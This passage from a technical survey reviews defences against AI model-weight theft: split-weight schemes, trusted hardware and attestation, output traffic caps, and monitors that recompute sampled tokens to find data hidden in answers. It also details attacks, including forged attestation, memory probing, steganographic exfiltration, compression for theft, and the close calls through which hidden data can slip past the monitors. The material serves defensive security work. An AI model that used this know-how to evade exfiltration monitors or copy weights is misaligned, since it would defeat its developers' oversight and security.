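A thief may also be able to exploit the exposed matrix itself. Components are always at right angles to each other, so anyone who sees the rows 1, −1 and −1, 1 in the example knows that the missing component has four equal entries and lacks only their value, 5. Refael and colleagues recognised this problem and concluded that the secure machine must keep at least two components.

But the same geometry also helps a thief when more components are missing. If a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix lacks 50 components, the thief can work out the missing directions from the exposed part and then has to find only a 50-by-50 table of numbers. That is 2,500 numbers per matrix instead of about 410,000, for a total of 175,000 across all 70 matrices. Rounding the exposed weights would make the missing directions harder to identify. The fine-tuning test used ordinary LoRA, which doesn't exploit this shortcut.

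### What SLIP-SEC proves

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) defines more precisely what SLIP is meant to guarantee. It calls a split safe if the exposed part hardly helps a thief who can already query the model. The paper proves that if the split is safe, an exposed machine that follows the protocol learns nothing useful from the messages beyond the model's input and output. If the masks are truly random, the masked messages look exactly like random numbers, so this part of the proof holds even against unlimited computing power.

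They also added a check for false answers. In the example, the secure machine secretly picks the numbers 2 and 5, multiplies the exposed matrix's two rows by them and adds the results, which gives −3 and 3. For the masked inputs 7 and 8, the check value is −3 · 7 + 3 · 8 = 3. The correct answer, −1 and 1, passes because 2 · (−1) + 5 · 1 is also 3. If the exposed machine returned −1 and 2, the result would be 8 and the secure machine would stop. With two such checks per layer and a 32-bit prime, the chance of a false answer passing anywhere in 224 layers is about one in 10<sup>17</sup>.

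The proof assumes that the split is safe, and the only evidence for this comes from SLIP's experiments. The proof also applies to a network that masks the values passed between all its layers, while SLIP splits only some layers and sends unmasked values to the others. If a split layer sits between two unsplit ones, the exposed machine has access to that layer's real inputs and outputs, which may be enough to solve for the missing weights. Splitting several layers in a row reduces this problem, but the proof doesn't cover that arrangement either. Nor does it cover attacks that exploit timing or other hardware side effects.

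### Shielding a few layers in protected hardware

The secure part of a model can also run on the same device as the rest, inside a trusted execution environment. This is a part of the processor designed so that the device's owner cannot read it. On phones and other small devices, a whole model can run up to 50 times slower there, so designers put a few layers inside and run the others on an ordinary GPU.

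Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested one example of each of five ways to choose the protected part:

| Design | What it protected in the test |
|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer |
| Serdab | The first four layers |
| Magnitude | The largest 1 percent of the weights |
| SOTER | A random 20 percent of the layers, with the others rescaled |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear layers, with the others disguised by matrix operations |

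The attacker starts with a public model that has already learned general skills, copies in whatever can be read from the exposed layers, and trains the result on the protected model's answers to questions. The number of questions is limited to less than 1 percent of the number of training examples, and each answer is only a label, such as "cat".

Stolen copies of models protected by the five designs were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made without seeing any weights. With no protection, stolen copies were 4.24 times as accurate. The exposed layers therefore gave the attacker 85 to 90 percent of the accuracy gain from seeing the whole model. They also made it easier to find out whether a particular example had been in the training data.

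Protecting more layers helped, but the right number depended on the model and the data, so a developer would have to repeat the attacks for every new model. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the designers training the complete model before dividing it. By then, the private data had influenced weights throughout the network.

Their own design, TEESlice, reverses this order. It leaves a public model unchanged outside the protected hardware, adds small private pieces inside, and trains only those pieces on private data. The software starts with large pieces and removes what it can without losing accuracy. In their tests, TEESlice gave the model as much protection as running all of it inside the protected hardware, with less than a tenth of the other designs' overhead and no measurable loss of accuracy.

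Like MARILL, TEESlice builds on a public model, so it can't hide all of a model that a developer has trained from scratch. Such a developer may be less exposed to this attack because no public model closely resembles the stolen one, but public language models keep improving and could give the thief a useful start. SLIP also divides a model after training it, and its tests did not include a thief who fills the gaps with another public model.

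### Spreading a model over many participants

Some projects are designed so that many people can train and run a model together without any of them being able to obtain a full copy. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) divide the network into stages of consecutive layers and give each stage to several participants. Participants can read the weights of their own stage, so a thief could collect all the stages over time by leaving and rejoining under new names.

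The protocol prevents this by changing the weights at regular intervals. At the boundary between two stages, one participant generates a random matrix and multiplies it into the weights on one side, and the neighbour multiplies its inverse into the weights on the other. Both then delete the random matrix. With one weight per stage and the random numbers 2 and 5, this looks as follows:

| | Stage 1 multiplies by | Stage 2 multiplies by | Whole model multiplies by |
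|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| After the first change | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |
| After the second change | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |

A thief who combines stage 1 from after the first change with stage 2 from after the second gets 12 · 0.5 = 6 instead of 30. In Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, each random matrix has more than four million entries. Anyone present during a change knows its matrix, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before they receive a stage.

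At 32-bit precision, Llama 3.2 1B and a smaller Qwen model predicted text as well after 10,000 changes as before. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up until the models were unusable, unless the participants kept a more precise copy on disk. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed answers by about 3 percent and used 10 percent more GPU memory. These tests simulated the participants on a single machine.

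Long and colleagues then gave an attacker all the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but with the layers taken from different times. The combined model initially performed no better than one with random weights. Retraining it to a modest level of performance took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to reach that level from scratch.

A thief could avoid the retraining by comparing how the same input looks at both times. In the example, an input of 1 leaves stage 1 as 12 after the first change and as 60 after the second, so the missing factor is 5 and the thief can correct the stolen weight. For Llama 3.2 1B, a repeated text of about 2,000 tokens might provide enough equations to do the same. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent, but if it worked, it would take almost no computation compared with training.

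The protocol also fails if attackers control enough machines at the same time. Transformer layers need matching weights at both of their boundaries, so the attackers have to collect every stage within three consecutive periods between changes. If each stage has *R* copies and the attackers control a fraction *p* of all machines, their chance of getting a particular stage in that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3*R*</sup>. Their chance of getting all *S* stages is that number to the power *S*.

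Suppose there are 20 stages with ten copies each, the weights change every 30 seconds, and the protocol reassigns machines at random after each change. A group with 1 percent of the machines would have about a one in 470,000 chance of getting the model within a year. A group with 5 percent would probably get it within a few hours. Long and colleagues suggest keeping each machine in the same stage, which would make the model harder to get. They also acknowledge that if the protection worked, nobody could inspect the full weights for safety problems or shut down a harmful model.

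### Shuffling weights in GPU memory

CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doesn't hide any of the weights. It is meant for a developer who controls the software on a rented server but not the surrounding hardware. An attacker there might tap the link to the GPU or copy its memory from another machine. Normally the weights lie in long, orderly blocks, which makes such a copy easy to interpret. CloakLM removes that order in three ways, which its designers call tiers:

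| Tier | What the software does | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fills the link to the GPU with meaningless traffic | 9 to 36 seconds of extra loading time |
| 1 | Loads the layers in random order | Negligible |
| 2 | Scatters the weights over memory in pages of two megabytes | About 1.5 seconds per GPU for each shuffle |

The server's own software keeps a map of the pages, so the model runs as before. Jain and colleagues tested models with 8 to 30 billion weights and found no measurable slowdown between shuffles. Shuffling once every 1,500 steps had little effect on overall speed, but more frequent shuffling slowed the server.

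The meaningless traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes through the link from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. To test the shuffling, the researchers copied a GPU's memory and tried different page orders, checking whether the model gave a known correct answer. They could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time with it.

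They also simulated Zhu and colleagues' attack, which had copied image classifiers by intercepting data on the link to the GPU. Loading the layers in random order reduced the stolen classifier's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing between its two possible answers.

Both tests used attacks designed for memory that is in order. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 10<sup>35</sup> ways, too many to try. But each page contains about a million readable 16-bit weights, and patterns in them could show a thief which pages belong together. Jain and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". CloakLM also offers no protection against an intruder who controls the server's operating system, because they can read the map.

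### What a thief would have to restore

The table compares what a thief lacks under each method with the cost of restoring it.

| Method | What the thief lacks | What the tests found | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIP | The largest components of some matrices | Ten passes of fine-tuning on public data were not enough | Using the exposed matrices to find the missing directions |
| Shielding some layers after training | The protected layers | A public model and relatively few queries restored most of the accuracy | None needed |
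| TEESlice | All the privately trained weights | Seeing the exposed part hardly helped | None found |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | The matrices that make the stages fit together | At least 60 percent of the computation for training from scratch | Observing the same inputs at two different times |
| CloakLM | The order of the memory pages | Eight hours of trial and error were not enough for 64 megabytes | Matching pages by patterns in the weights |

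CloakLM leaves a thief the least to restore. A terabyte of weights fills 500,000 pages, but a list of their correct order takes up only about a megabyte. The thief needs a good way to sort the pages, but no training data or retraining.

SLIP also lets the developer refuse to generate tokens for a thief, an advantage the table doesn't show. Until the thief restores the missing components, they need the secure machine for every token. A thief who has sorted CloakLM's pages or aligned the stages of a distributed model can run the copy without anyone's permission.

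The 60 percent for Unextractable Protocol Models is the only measured cost that comes close to that of training a new model. For GPT-4, 60 percent of the reported training cost would be about $47 million. A competitor might prefer to spend a little more and train its own. A well-funded state could afford either, but would have good reason to look for an easier way first.

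## Running readable weights inside protected hardware

A developer can run the whole model inside a trusted execution environment, the protected hardware in which TEESlice keeps only its private pieces. This approach leaves the weights whole and is meant to stop anyone from copying them while a chip computes with them, whereas disguising the weights makes a stolen copy harder to use. According to Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), the model inside runs on unencrypted weights. The chip therefore does the same calculations as usual, at nearly the same speed.

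Take again the one-terabyte model on a rented server with eight GPUs. In their 2025 design paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment, including the server's operating system, storage and network. The developer no longer has to trust those parts, but still has to trust others:

| Step | What happens | Whom or what the developer has to trust |
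|---|---|---|
| Start | The main processor and the GPUs check the signatures on their built-in software | The chip makers, and everyone who handled the chips before delivery |
| Isolation | The main processor encrypts the memory that the developer's software will use | The processor's design |
| Attestation | The chips sign reports of the software they have loaded | The signing keys in the chips, and the makers' lists of approved software |
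| Key release | A key service checks the reports and sends the key for the weights | The key service, and anyone who can change its rules |
| Transfer | The developer's program decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPUs | That program and NVIDIA's driver |
| Computation | The GPUs decrypt the weights and run the model | The GPUs' access controls, and anyone who can open the server |

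### Starting the machine and checking its software

Cloud providers divide a physical server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor, the software that manages them, can normally read their memory. Processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP can run a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and decrypts the data only inside the chip.

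The GPU needs protection of its own. NVIDIA has published few details of how this works, so in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed it for the H100 from patents, driver code and experiments. When the GPU starts, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the GPU's built-in software before running it. The driver in the confidential virtual machine then agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, much as two machines do in a TLS handshake. Both sides derive 44 keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also blocks the rest of the server from most of its memory.

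The developer can't see any of this remotely, so the chips have to provide evidence. They do this through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement identifying its hardware and the software running on it. The statement contains measurements, which are hashes of the software the chip has loaded.

NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its own software, and signs a certificate for that key with the burned-in key. It then uses the attestation key to sign a report containing 64 measurements. A verification program compares these measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for approved software, and queries an NVIDIA server to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

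In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues describe, the program that checks the GPU runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the main processor's report on that machine's software covers it. The developer can therefore rely on the GPU check if the processor's report is genuine, but a forged report could mean that the check never took place.

### Releasing the key to an approved program

The key service compares the measurements in the report with those of a program the developer has approved. If they match, it encrypts the data key with the temporary public key in the report. The approved program then decrypts the whole model, so an error in that program can expose the weights even if every chip works correctly.

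Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a small, general-purpose loading program that only decrypts and runs a model. It must not contain secrets, because its code isn't encrypted and anyone with a copy can study it. The developer should start from an empty system image and add only the software libraries the program needs, since each one may contain a flaw. If the program doesn't change with every new model, the developer can review it less often.

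The key service must refuse a program that could otherwise pass if it is running in debug mode, which lets an outsider watch what it does, or if it is an old version with a known flaw. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in version 1 of the loading program and replaces it with version 2, but leaves the hash of version 1 on the approved list. An attacker can start version 1 on a server they control, get a genuine attestation report, receive the key, and use the flaw to read the weights. The developer has to remove the old hash as soon as it finds the flaw.

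A developer that runs its own key service doesn't have to trust the cloud provider to follow these rules, but the service has to check attestation reports correctly, which is hard to program. If it checks a signature incorrectly, an attacker may get a malicious program approved.

The developer can also run the key service inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as requiring this. Some of these environments have no permanent storage, so the developer has to keep the environment running continuously, with the key in its encrypted memory, or find another safe way to recover the key after a restart.

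These measures protect the weights only once they enter the system. The developer could also train the most dangerous models inside a trusted execution environment, so that its own staff never have direct access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention this option but leave its design to others.

### Sending the weights to the GPU

The GPU can't read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver encrypts the weights with one of the shared keys and puts them in a buffer that both sides can reach. The GPU then fetches and decrypts them. Each side counts the messages, so the GPU rejects an old message if an attacker resends it. A recorder on this link, like the one in the Hermes attack, would capture only encrypted weights.

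Encryption slows model loading. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured transfer speeds to a B200 GPU of about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. If each of the eight GPUs receives 125 gigabytes, loading takes between 12.5 and 36 seconds instead of about 2.4. This delay occurs only when the server starts.

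With this method, the weights are briefly in plaintext in the main processor, after the program decrypts them from storage and before the driver encrypts them again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the GPU sends its own report to the key service and receives the key directly. The main processor would then only forward encrypted data, so the developer wouldn't have to trust it with the weights. NVIDIA's current method instead depends on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

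Newer GPUs and processors are due to replace the shared buffer with a direct encrypted connection. That would speed up loading, but Asad and Grunseid found that their system still lacked the necessary hardware and driver support in June 2026.

### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Published accounts disagree about what happens to the weights after they arrive. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory. Gu and colleagues say that data must be in plaintext there for the GPU to process it, and the designers of CloakLM say the same. NVIDIA's own documents suggest that the answer depends on the chip:

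| GPU | Link to the main processor | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper generation) | Encrypted | Not encrypted when eight GPUs work together | Plaintext behind access controls |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | Encrypted | Encrypted | Probably plaintext behind access controls |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell generation) | Encrypted | None, with one GPU per virtual machine | Encrypted |

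The entry for the RTX PRO 6000 comes from NVIDIA's release notes (2025), which list encryption of the traffic between this GPU and its external memory. The notes also describe the H100 and B200 but mention no such encryption for them. This is probably because the H100 and B200 have memory stacks in the same package as the processor, whereas the RTX PRO 6000 has separate memory chips connected by wiring on the card, which is much easier to tap.

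The claim that the B200's memory holds plaintext is an inference from NVIDIA's silence. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) leaves some doubt because it mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories". It doesn't specify which GPUs, or whether the keys protect the memory itself or the data on its way there. But Asad and Grunseid, who ran their tests on B200s, list only the links to the main processor and between GPUs as connections that confidential computing encrypts. They leave out GPU memory, and they did not test whether it was encrypted. Their general statement is therefore weak evidence against Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100 in detail.

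If the B200's memory holds plaintext, an attacker would have to get past the access controls or open the chip package to read it. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Even the RTX PRO 6000 has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply with them.

The links between GPUs also need protection, because an eavesdropper could work out weights from the intermediate results they carry. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA left these links unencrypted on the H100 for speed. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted links for up to eight Blackwell GPUs, although NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still limited a confidential virtual machine to one B200.

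### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on the same server, once with confidential computing and once without. They used one, four or eight B200 GPUs, depending on the test. The results vary widely:

| Task | GPUs | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on unmodified SGLang | 1 | 34–39% fewer tokens per second |
| Qwen2.5-72B on modified SGLang, 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers | 1 | Less than 1% fewer |
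| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% fewer |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers | 8 | About 3% fewer |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers | 8 | About 14% fewer |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 11–13% longer |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% longer |

Much of the slowdown on a single GPU occurs because confidential computing adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the main processor sends to the GPU. In a test with a model of nine billion weights, producing the next token for a batch of requests took about 185 instructions, and the added delay raised the time from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds.

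Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a long sequence of instructions and sending it to the GPU as a single unit. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, confidential computing made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the instructions separately, but 1.04 times as long when it sent them together.

SGLang, a program for serving language models, had a different problem. It normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. Under confidential computing, the GPU had to wait for the copying to finish, which accounts for the loss of 34 to 39 percent. Asad and Grunseid almost eliminated this loss by moving the copying to a separate thread. They tested the modified version mainly on a larger model than Qwen3-8B, so the table doesn't give a direct before-and-after comparison. The larger model still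 lost up to 6.5 percent with some longer prompts and answers.

With several GPUs, encryption also slows the traffic between them by about 10 to 18 percent. The GPUs exchange large amounts of data while they process the prompt, and much less for each token of the answer, so the overall slowdown is smaller when the answer is long. MiniMax-M2.7 ran about 14 percent slower with short answers but only slightly slower with long ones. Training requires constant exchanges between GPUs, and software changes can't remove the encryption on these exchanges.

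Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and they put the performance loss at 1 to 3 percent for a well-configured system. Their figure for training, 10 to 13 percent, leaves out the slower 8-bit run. NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, also reports minimal losses from its own test. These figures and the 10 to 20 percent given by CloakLM's designers can all be right, because the loss depends so much on the software and the length of the answers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works.

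Even the largest of these losses is small compared with the slowdown from computing on divided weights. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would take about 10.3 seconds with a 3 percent loss and 16.4 seconds with a 39 percent loss. SIGMA, one of the faster systems for secure multi-party computation, was estimated to take about four days.

### What IBM's study of the H100 found

Gu and colleagues looked for information that someone in control of the server could still read or change. They first tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the area through which the server controls the GPU. About 8 percent of the positions returned a value without confidential computing, but only 1,042 positions did when it was on. The researchers could not tell what most of these are for because NVIDIA doesn't publish that information, so they asked the company.

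They found more serious gaps in the messages between the driver and the GPU. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of control commands but leaves their headers and queue positions readable. An attacker can track which commands are active, and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them by changing the queue. An attacker can also estimate the size of some transfers from how long they take.

Another gap is in how GPU memory is erased before someone else uses it. The driver signs the erase commands but doesn't encrypt them, so an attacker can read them but can't alter them. The attacker may also be able to tamper with the signal that marks an erasure as finished. NVIDIA added separate keys for these commands in a later driver, but at the time of the study the driver still didn't use the encryption key.

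The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA. None of the findings let them read any weights, but they couldn't fully examine the route the weights take, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for GPU programs. They could only infer that CUDA encrypts the data. Asad and Grunseid provide some support for this inference. While they copied 8.25 gibibytes from a B200 to the main processor, they recorded 17,505 decryption operations covering 8.44 gibibytes, so the software was evidently encrypting bulk data in that direction.

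Gu and colleagues also warn that an attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine defeats the GPU's protection as well, because the virtual machine controls the GPU and handles the data before sending it there. They cite eight earlier studies of security flaws in AMD's technology and four of flaws in Intel's. Chip makers can fix many such flaws by updating the processor's built-in software, but a developer has to make sure its cloud provider has installed the updates.

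### Patterns in encrypted memory

Some attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. On the affected Intel and AMD processors, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can't read the data but can see when an encrypted value repeats. If a program repeatedly writes a 0 or a 1 to the same address and the observer sees the encrypted values X, Y, Y, X, the program must have written either 0110 or 1001. Processors could prevent this by using a new random value for every write, but that would take extra memory and time.

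HyperTheft, an attack that researchers presented in 2024, uses such patterns to steal a model without special equipment. An attacker who controls the hypervisor observes the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine while a neural network runs in it. The researchers trained a second network to turn these observations into weights. The resulting weights differed from the originals, but a model that used them behaved similarly.

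The attack worked on networks that ran on the main processor. It does not apply directly to a large language model on a GPU, because the hypervisor can't read the GPU's protected memory even in encrypted form. Newer AMD processors can also hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, which blocks this way of observing it.

### TEE.fail and forged attestation

Even when the hypervisor can't see encrypted memory, someone who taps the wires can. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a probe that records the traffic between a server's main processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard type. Patterns in this traffic revealed private attestation keys, which the researchers could use to forge reports that looked genuine. They also made GPU work pass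 attestation while it ran outside any protected environment.

A thief who can forge attestation doesn't have to break into the server that runs the model. The key service decides whether to release the data key based only on the attestation report. If the report contains the approved program's hash, a valid signature and the thief's own public key, the service encrypts the data key with that public key, and the thief can then decrypt a stolen copy of the weight file on an ordinary computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed forged attestation as a risk four months earlier, including forgery with a stolen signing key.

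A thief could also use an attestation key extracted from a server they bought themselves, because the manufacturer's certificate proves only that the processor is genuine, not who owns it. The developer can prevent this by having the key service accept reports only from machines the developer has registered. The thief would then have to attach a probe to one of those machines.

Intel and AMD responded that their technologies are not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against probes on DDR memory as one of NVIDIA's goals, though they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". But NVIDIA depends on the main processor to encrypt that memory, and TEE.fail defeated that encryption. Developers who rely on NVIDIA's stated goal are therefore exposed to an attack that neither Intel nor AMD has promised to prevent.

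An update is unlikely to protect existing machines from TEE.fail, because it exploits the encryption method built into the hardware. AMD was able to fix an earlier flaw called BadRAM, in which a tampered memory module reported a false size, by changing the processor's built-in software. Programs can disguise their most sensitive values with random numbers before writing them to memory, but this slows the programs down, and programmers have to do it separately for each one.

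For now, the main defence is to keep strangers away from the registered servers and to check those servers for added hardware. A developer with its own data centre can do this itself, but one that rents servers has to leave it to the cloud provider, whose staff are among the people confidential computing is supposed to keep away from the weights.

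## Limiting what can leave an inference server

An intruder who can read every weight in plaintext, either because they got past the protected hardware or because the server doesn't use any, still has to get a copy out of the data centre. The size of the weights makes this harder. An inference server, which runs a finished model for customers, mostly sends out text. A 500-token answer is about two kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is as large as about 500 million answers.

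A developer can cap an inference server's outgoing traffic at roughly what customers need. An intruder then has to send the weights out slowly, which gives the developer time to notice.

### How long a theft would take

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how much time a thief would need. In their scenario, the developer checks that everything leaving the server looks like an ordinary answer. The thief opens customer accounts, asks questions from them, and has the compromised server hide pieces of the weights in its replies. Hiding data in harmless-looking content is called steganography. The theft takes *T* days:

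*T* = *M* · *c* / (*E* · *N* · *s*)

- *M* is the size of the model in bits.
- *c* is the compressed size divided by the original size.
- *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day.
- *N* is the number of accounts the thief uses each day.
- *s* is the fraction of the output that can carry hidden data.

If the developer has the same chance *p* of discovering the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

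Brown and colleagues assumed a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 28.8 trillion bits. They also assumed that the average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. A thief who controls 200,000 accounts out of 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the text they receive for hidden data, could steal 4.8 billion bits a day. Stealing the whole model would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size first would reduce this to 188 days. If the chance of discovery is 0.1 percent per day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25 percent to 83 percent.

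Services that also produce images, speech or video have to allow far more outgoing traffic. The same assumptions give these times:

| What the average user receives per day | Without compression | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

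The success rates depend heavily on the assumed chance of discovery. If that chance is 1 percent per day instead of 0.1 percent, the thief's chance of completing the 188-day theft falls from 83 percent to 15 percent. The formula also treats discovery as equally likely whether the thief uses ten accounts or 200,000, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

### Why a thief can compress more than a service

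A service needs its weights in a form the chip can use quickly for every token. According to Brown and colleagues, services commonly compress models to half or a quarter of their original size. A thief only has to unpack the stolen copy once, and can then train it further to repair the damage from compression.

Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, which they call 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. They then unpacked the model and trained it on a billion tokens, about one seven-thousandth of the text used for the original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. A compression method designed for services scored 23.5 percent at the same size, no better than guessing. A model with random weights also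 did no better than guessing after the same training, so the restored model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

MMLU doesn't show all of the damage. On ordinary web text, the model's perplexity (its difficulty in predicting the text) rose from about 27 to 40. Results were also weaker for the larger Qwen2-7B, whose MMLU score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at 1.5 bits per weight, though the researchers trained it on only 50 million tokens afterwards. Compression to 1/32 would leave half a bit per weight, slightly less than in any of these tests. With the 14-fold compression they did test, the text-only theft would take 431 days.

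Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that Llama-3-70B could be compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They based this on how closely the reconstructed weights matched the originals. They didn't restore the model and measure its performance, so the figure doesn't show that a thief would get a useful copy.

### Traffic caps and changes to the weights

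A traffic cap works only if it is enforced by a machine the intruder doesn't control and covers all the servers together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is only 100 megabytes per server, which might not look unusual. The paper also recommends letting a message out only if it answers a customer's request, so that the intruder can't simply start sending.

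Developers can make a cap much tighter by separating text from other media. Brown and colleagues suggest that the server holding the language model should send only text to other machines, which turn it into speech or video. The cap on the language model's server then only has to allow for text. In the table, copying the weights out takes seven minutes under a cap that allows for other media and 188 days under a text-only cap.

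They also tested three ways to protect the weights themselves. The first was to train a model so that its weights are harder to compress. This made the compressed copy of a small Qwen model only 3 to 10 percent larger, which would lengthen a 188-day theft to 206 days at most.

The second was to change the weights regularly so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, as in Long and colleagues' protocol. But some products of the weight matrices stay the same through every change, and a thief can use them to convert the pieces to a common form. Brown and colleagues recovered one layer this way with only tens of training steps. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief, but developers can't rely on it.

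The third was to add a watermark, a hidden pattern of tiny changes to the weights. The pattern holds 128 bits, enough to record when and where the developer installed that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second per layer, and the researchers could still read all 128 bits after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test whether a thief could remove the watermark, and they reported no test on heavily compressed weights.

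Brown and colleagues consider watermarks the most attractive of the three because they are cheap and fairly robust. A watermark can show which data centre a stolen copy came from, which could help the developer fix the vulnerability or take the thief to court, but it doesn't prevent theft. The developer can read the mark only with access to the stolen weights, which it is unlikely to get if the thief keeps them on a private server.

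### Recomputing answers to find hidden data

Traffic caps limit how much an inference server sends, but data can still be hidden in its answers. Rinberg and colleagues proposed checking for this by recomputing the answers.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the service usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. If "large" has a probability of 60 percent and "big" 40 percent, the service draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "large" if the number is below 0.6. An intruder could instead leak data by choosing "large" to send a 0 bit and "big" to send a 1 bit. Customers would not notice, because both words fit.

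The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone with the weights, the question and the seed can recompute which word the service should have picked. If the random number was 0.37, the service should have picked "large", so "big" is a mismatch.

In Rinberg and colleagues' design, a trusted machine logs every question, answer and random seed, and an isolated server recomputes a random sample of the answers. Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the server already has the full text and can check every position at once. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

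Honest servers also produce mismatches, because chips add numbers in different orders depending on how busy they are, and rounding then changes the probabilities slightly. If the random number is 0.5999, one honest machine may pick "large" and another "big". When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, about 5 percent of the positions in the resulting texts had two different continuations.

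The check has to tolerate such close calls, and an intruder can hide data in them. If the check would accept either of two tokens, the choice between them can carry one bit, and a choice among eight can carry three. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues concluded that the check would reduce the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be, so a theft that would take one day without the check would take more than 200.

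This limit was calculated from ordinary questions, not measured by catching real or simulated thieves, and an intruder could look for questions that produce more close calls. The paper is also inconsistent about false alarms, giving a rate below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. Harmless 500-token answers would average five false alarms each at 1 percent, and one in every twenty answers at 0.01 percent.

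The method also requires that the checking server is not compromised, that the log is complete, and that the intruder cannot predict which answers the server will check or influence the seeds. Even then, the intruder could send data by means other than the text, for example by encoding it in the delays between tokens. The developer would have to block such routes separately.

### Adding up evidence over many answers

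A patient intruder can make each answer only slightly suspicious, but an alarm that responds to every odd token will go off constantly on honest servers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) therefore combine the evidence from many answers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper.

The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1. Suppose 10 percent of honest answers contain a certain kind of mismatch. The monitor could multiply the score by 5.5 for each answer that contains one and by 0.5 for each answer that doesn't. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 · 5.5 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. An intruder who causes more mismatches can push it up.

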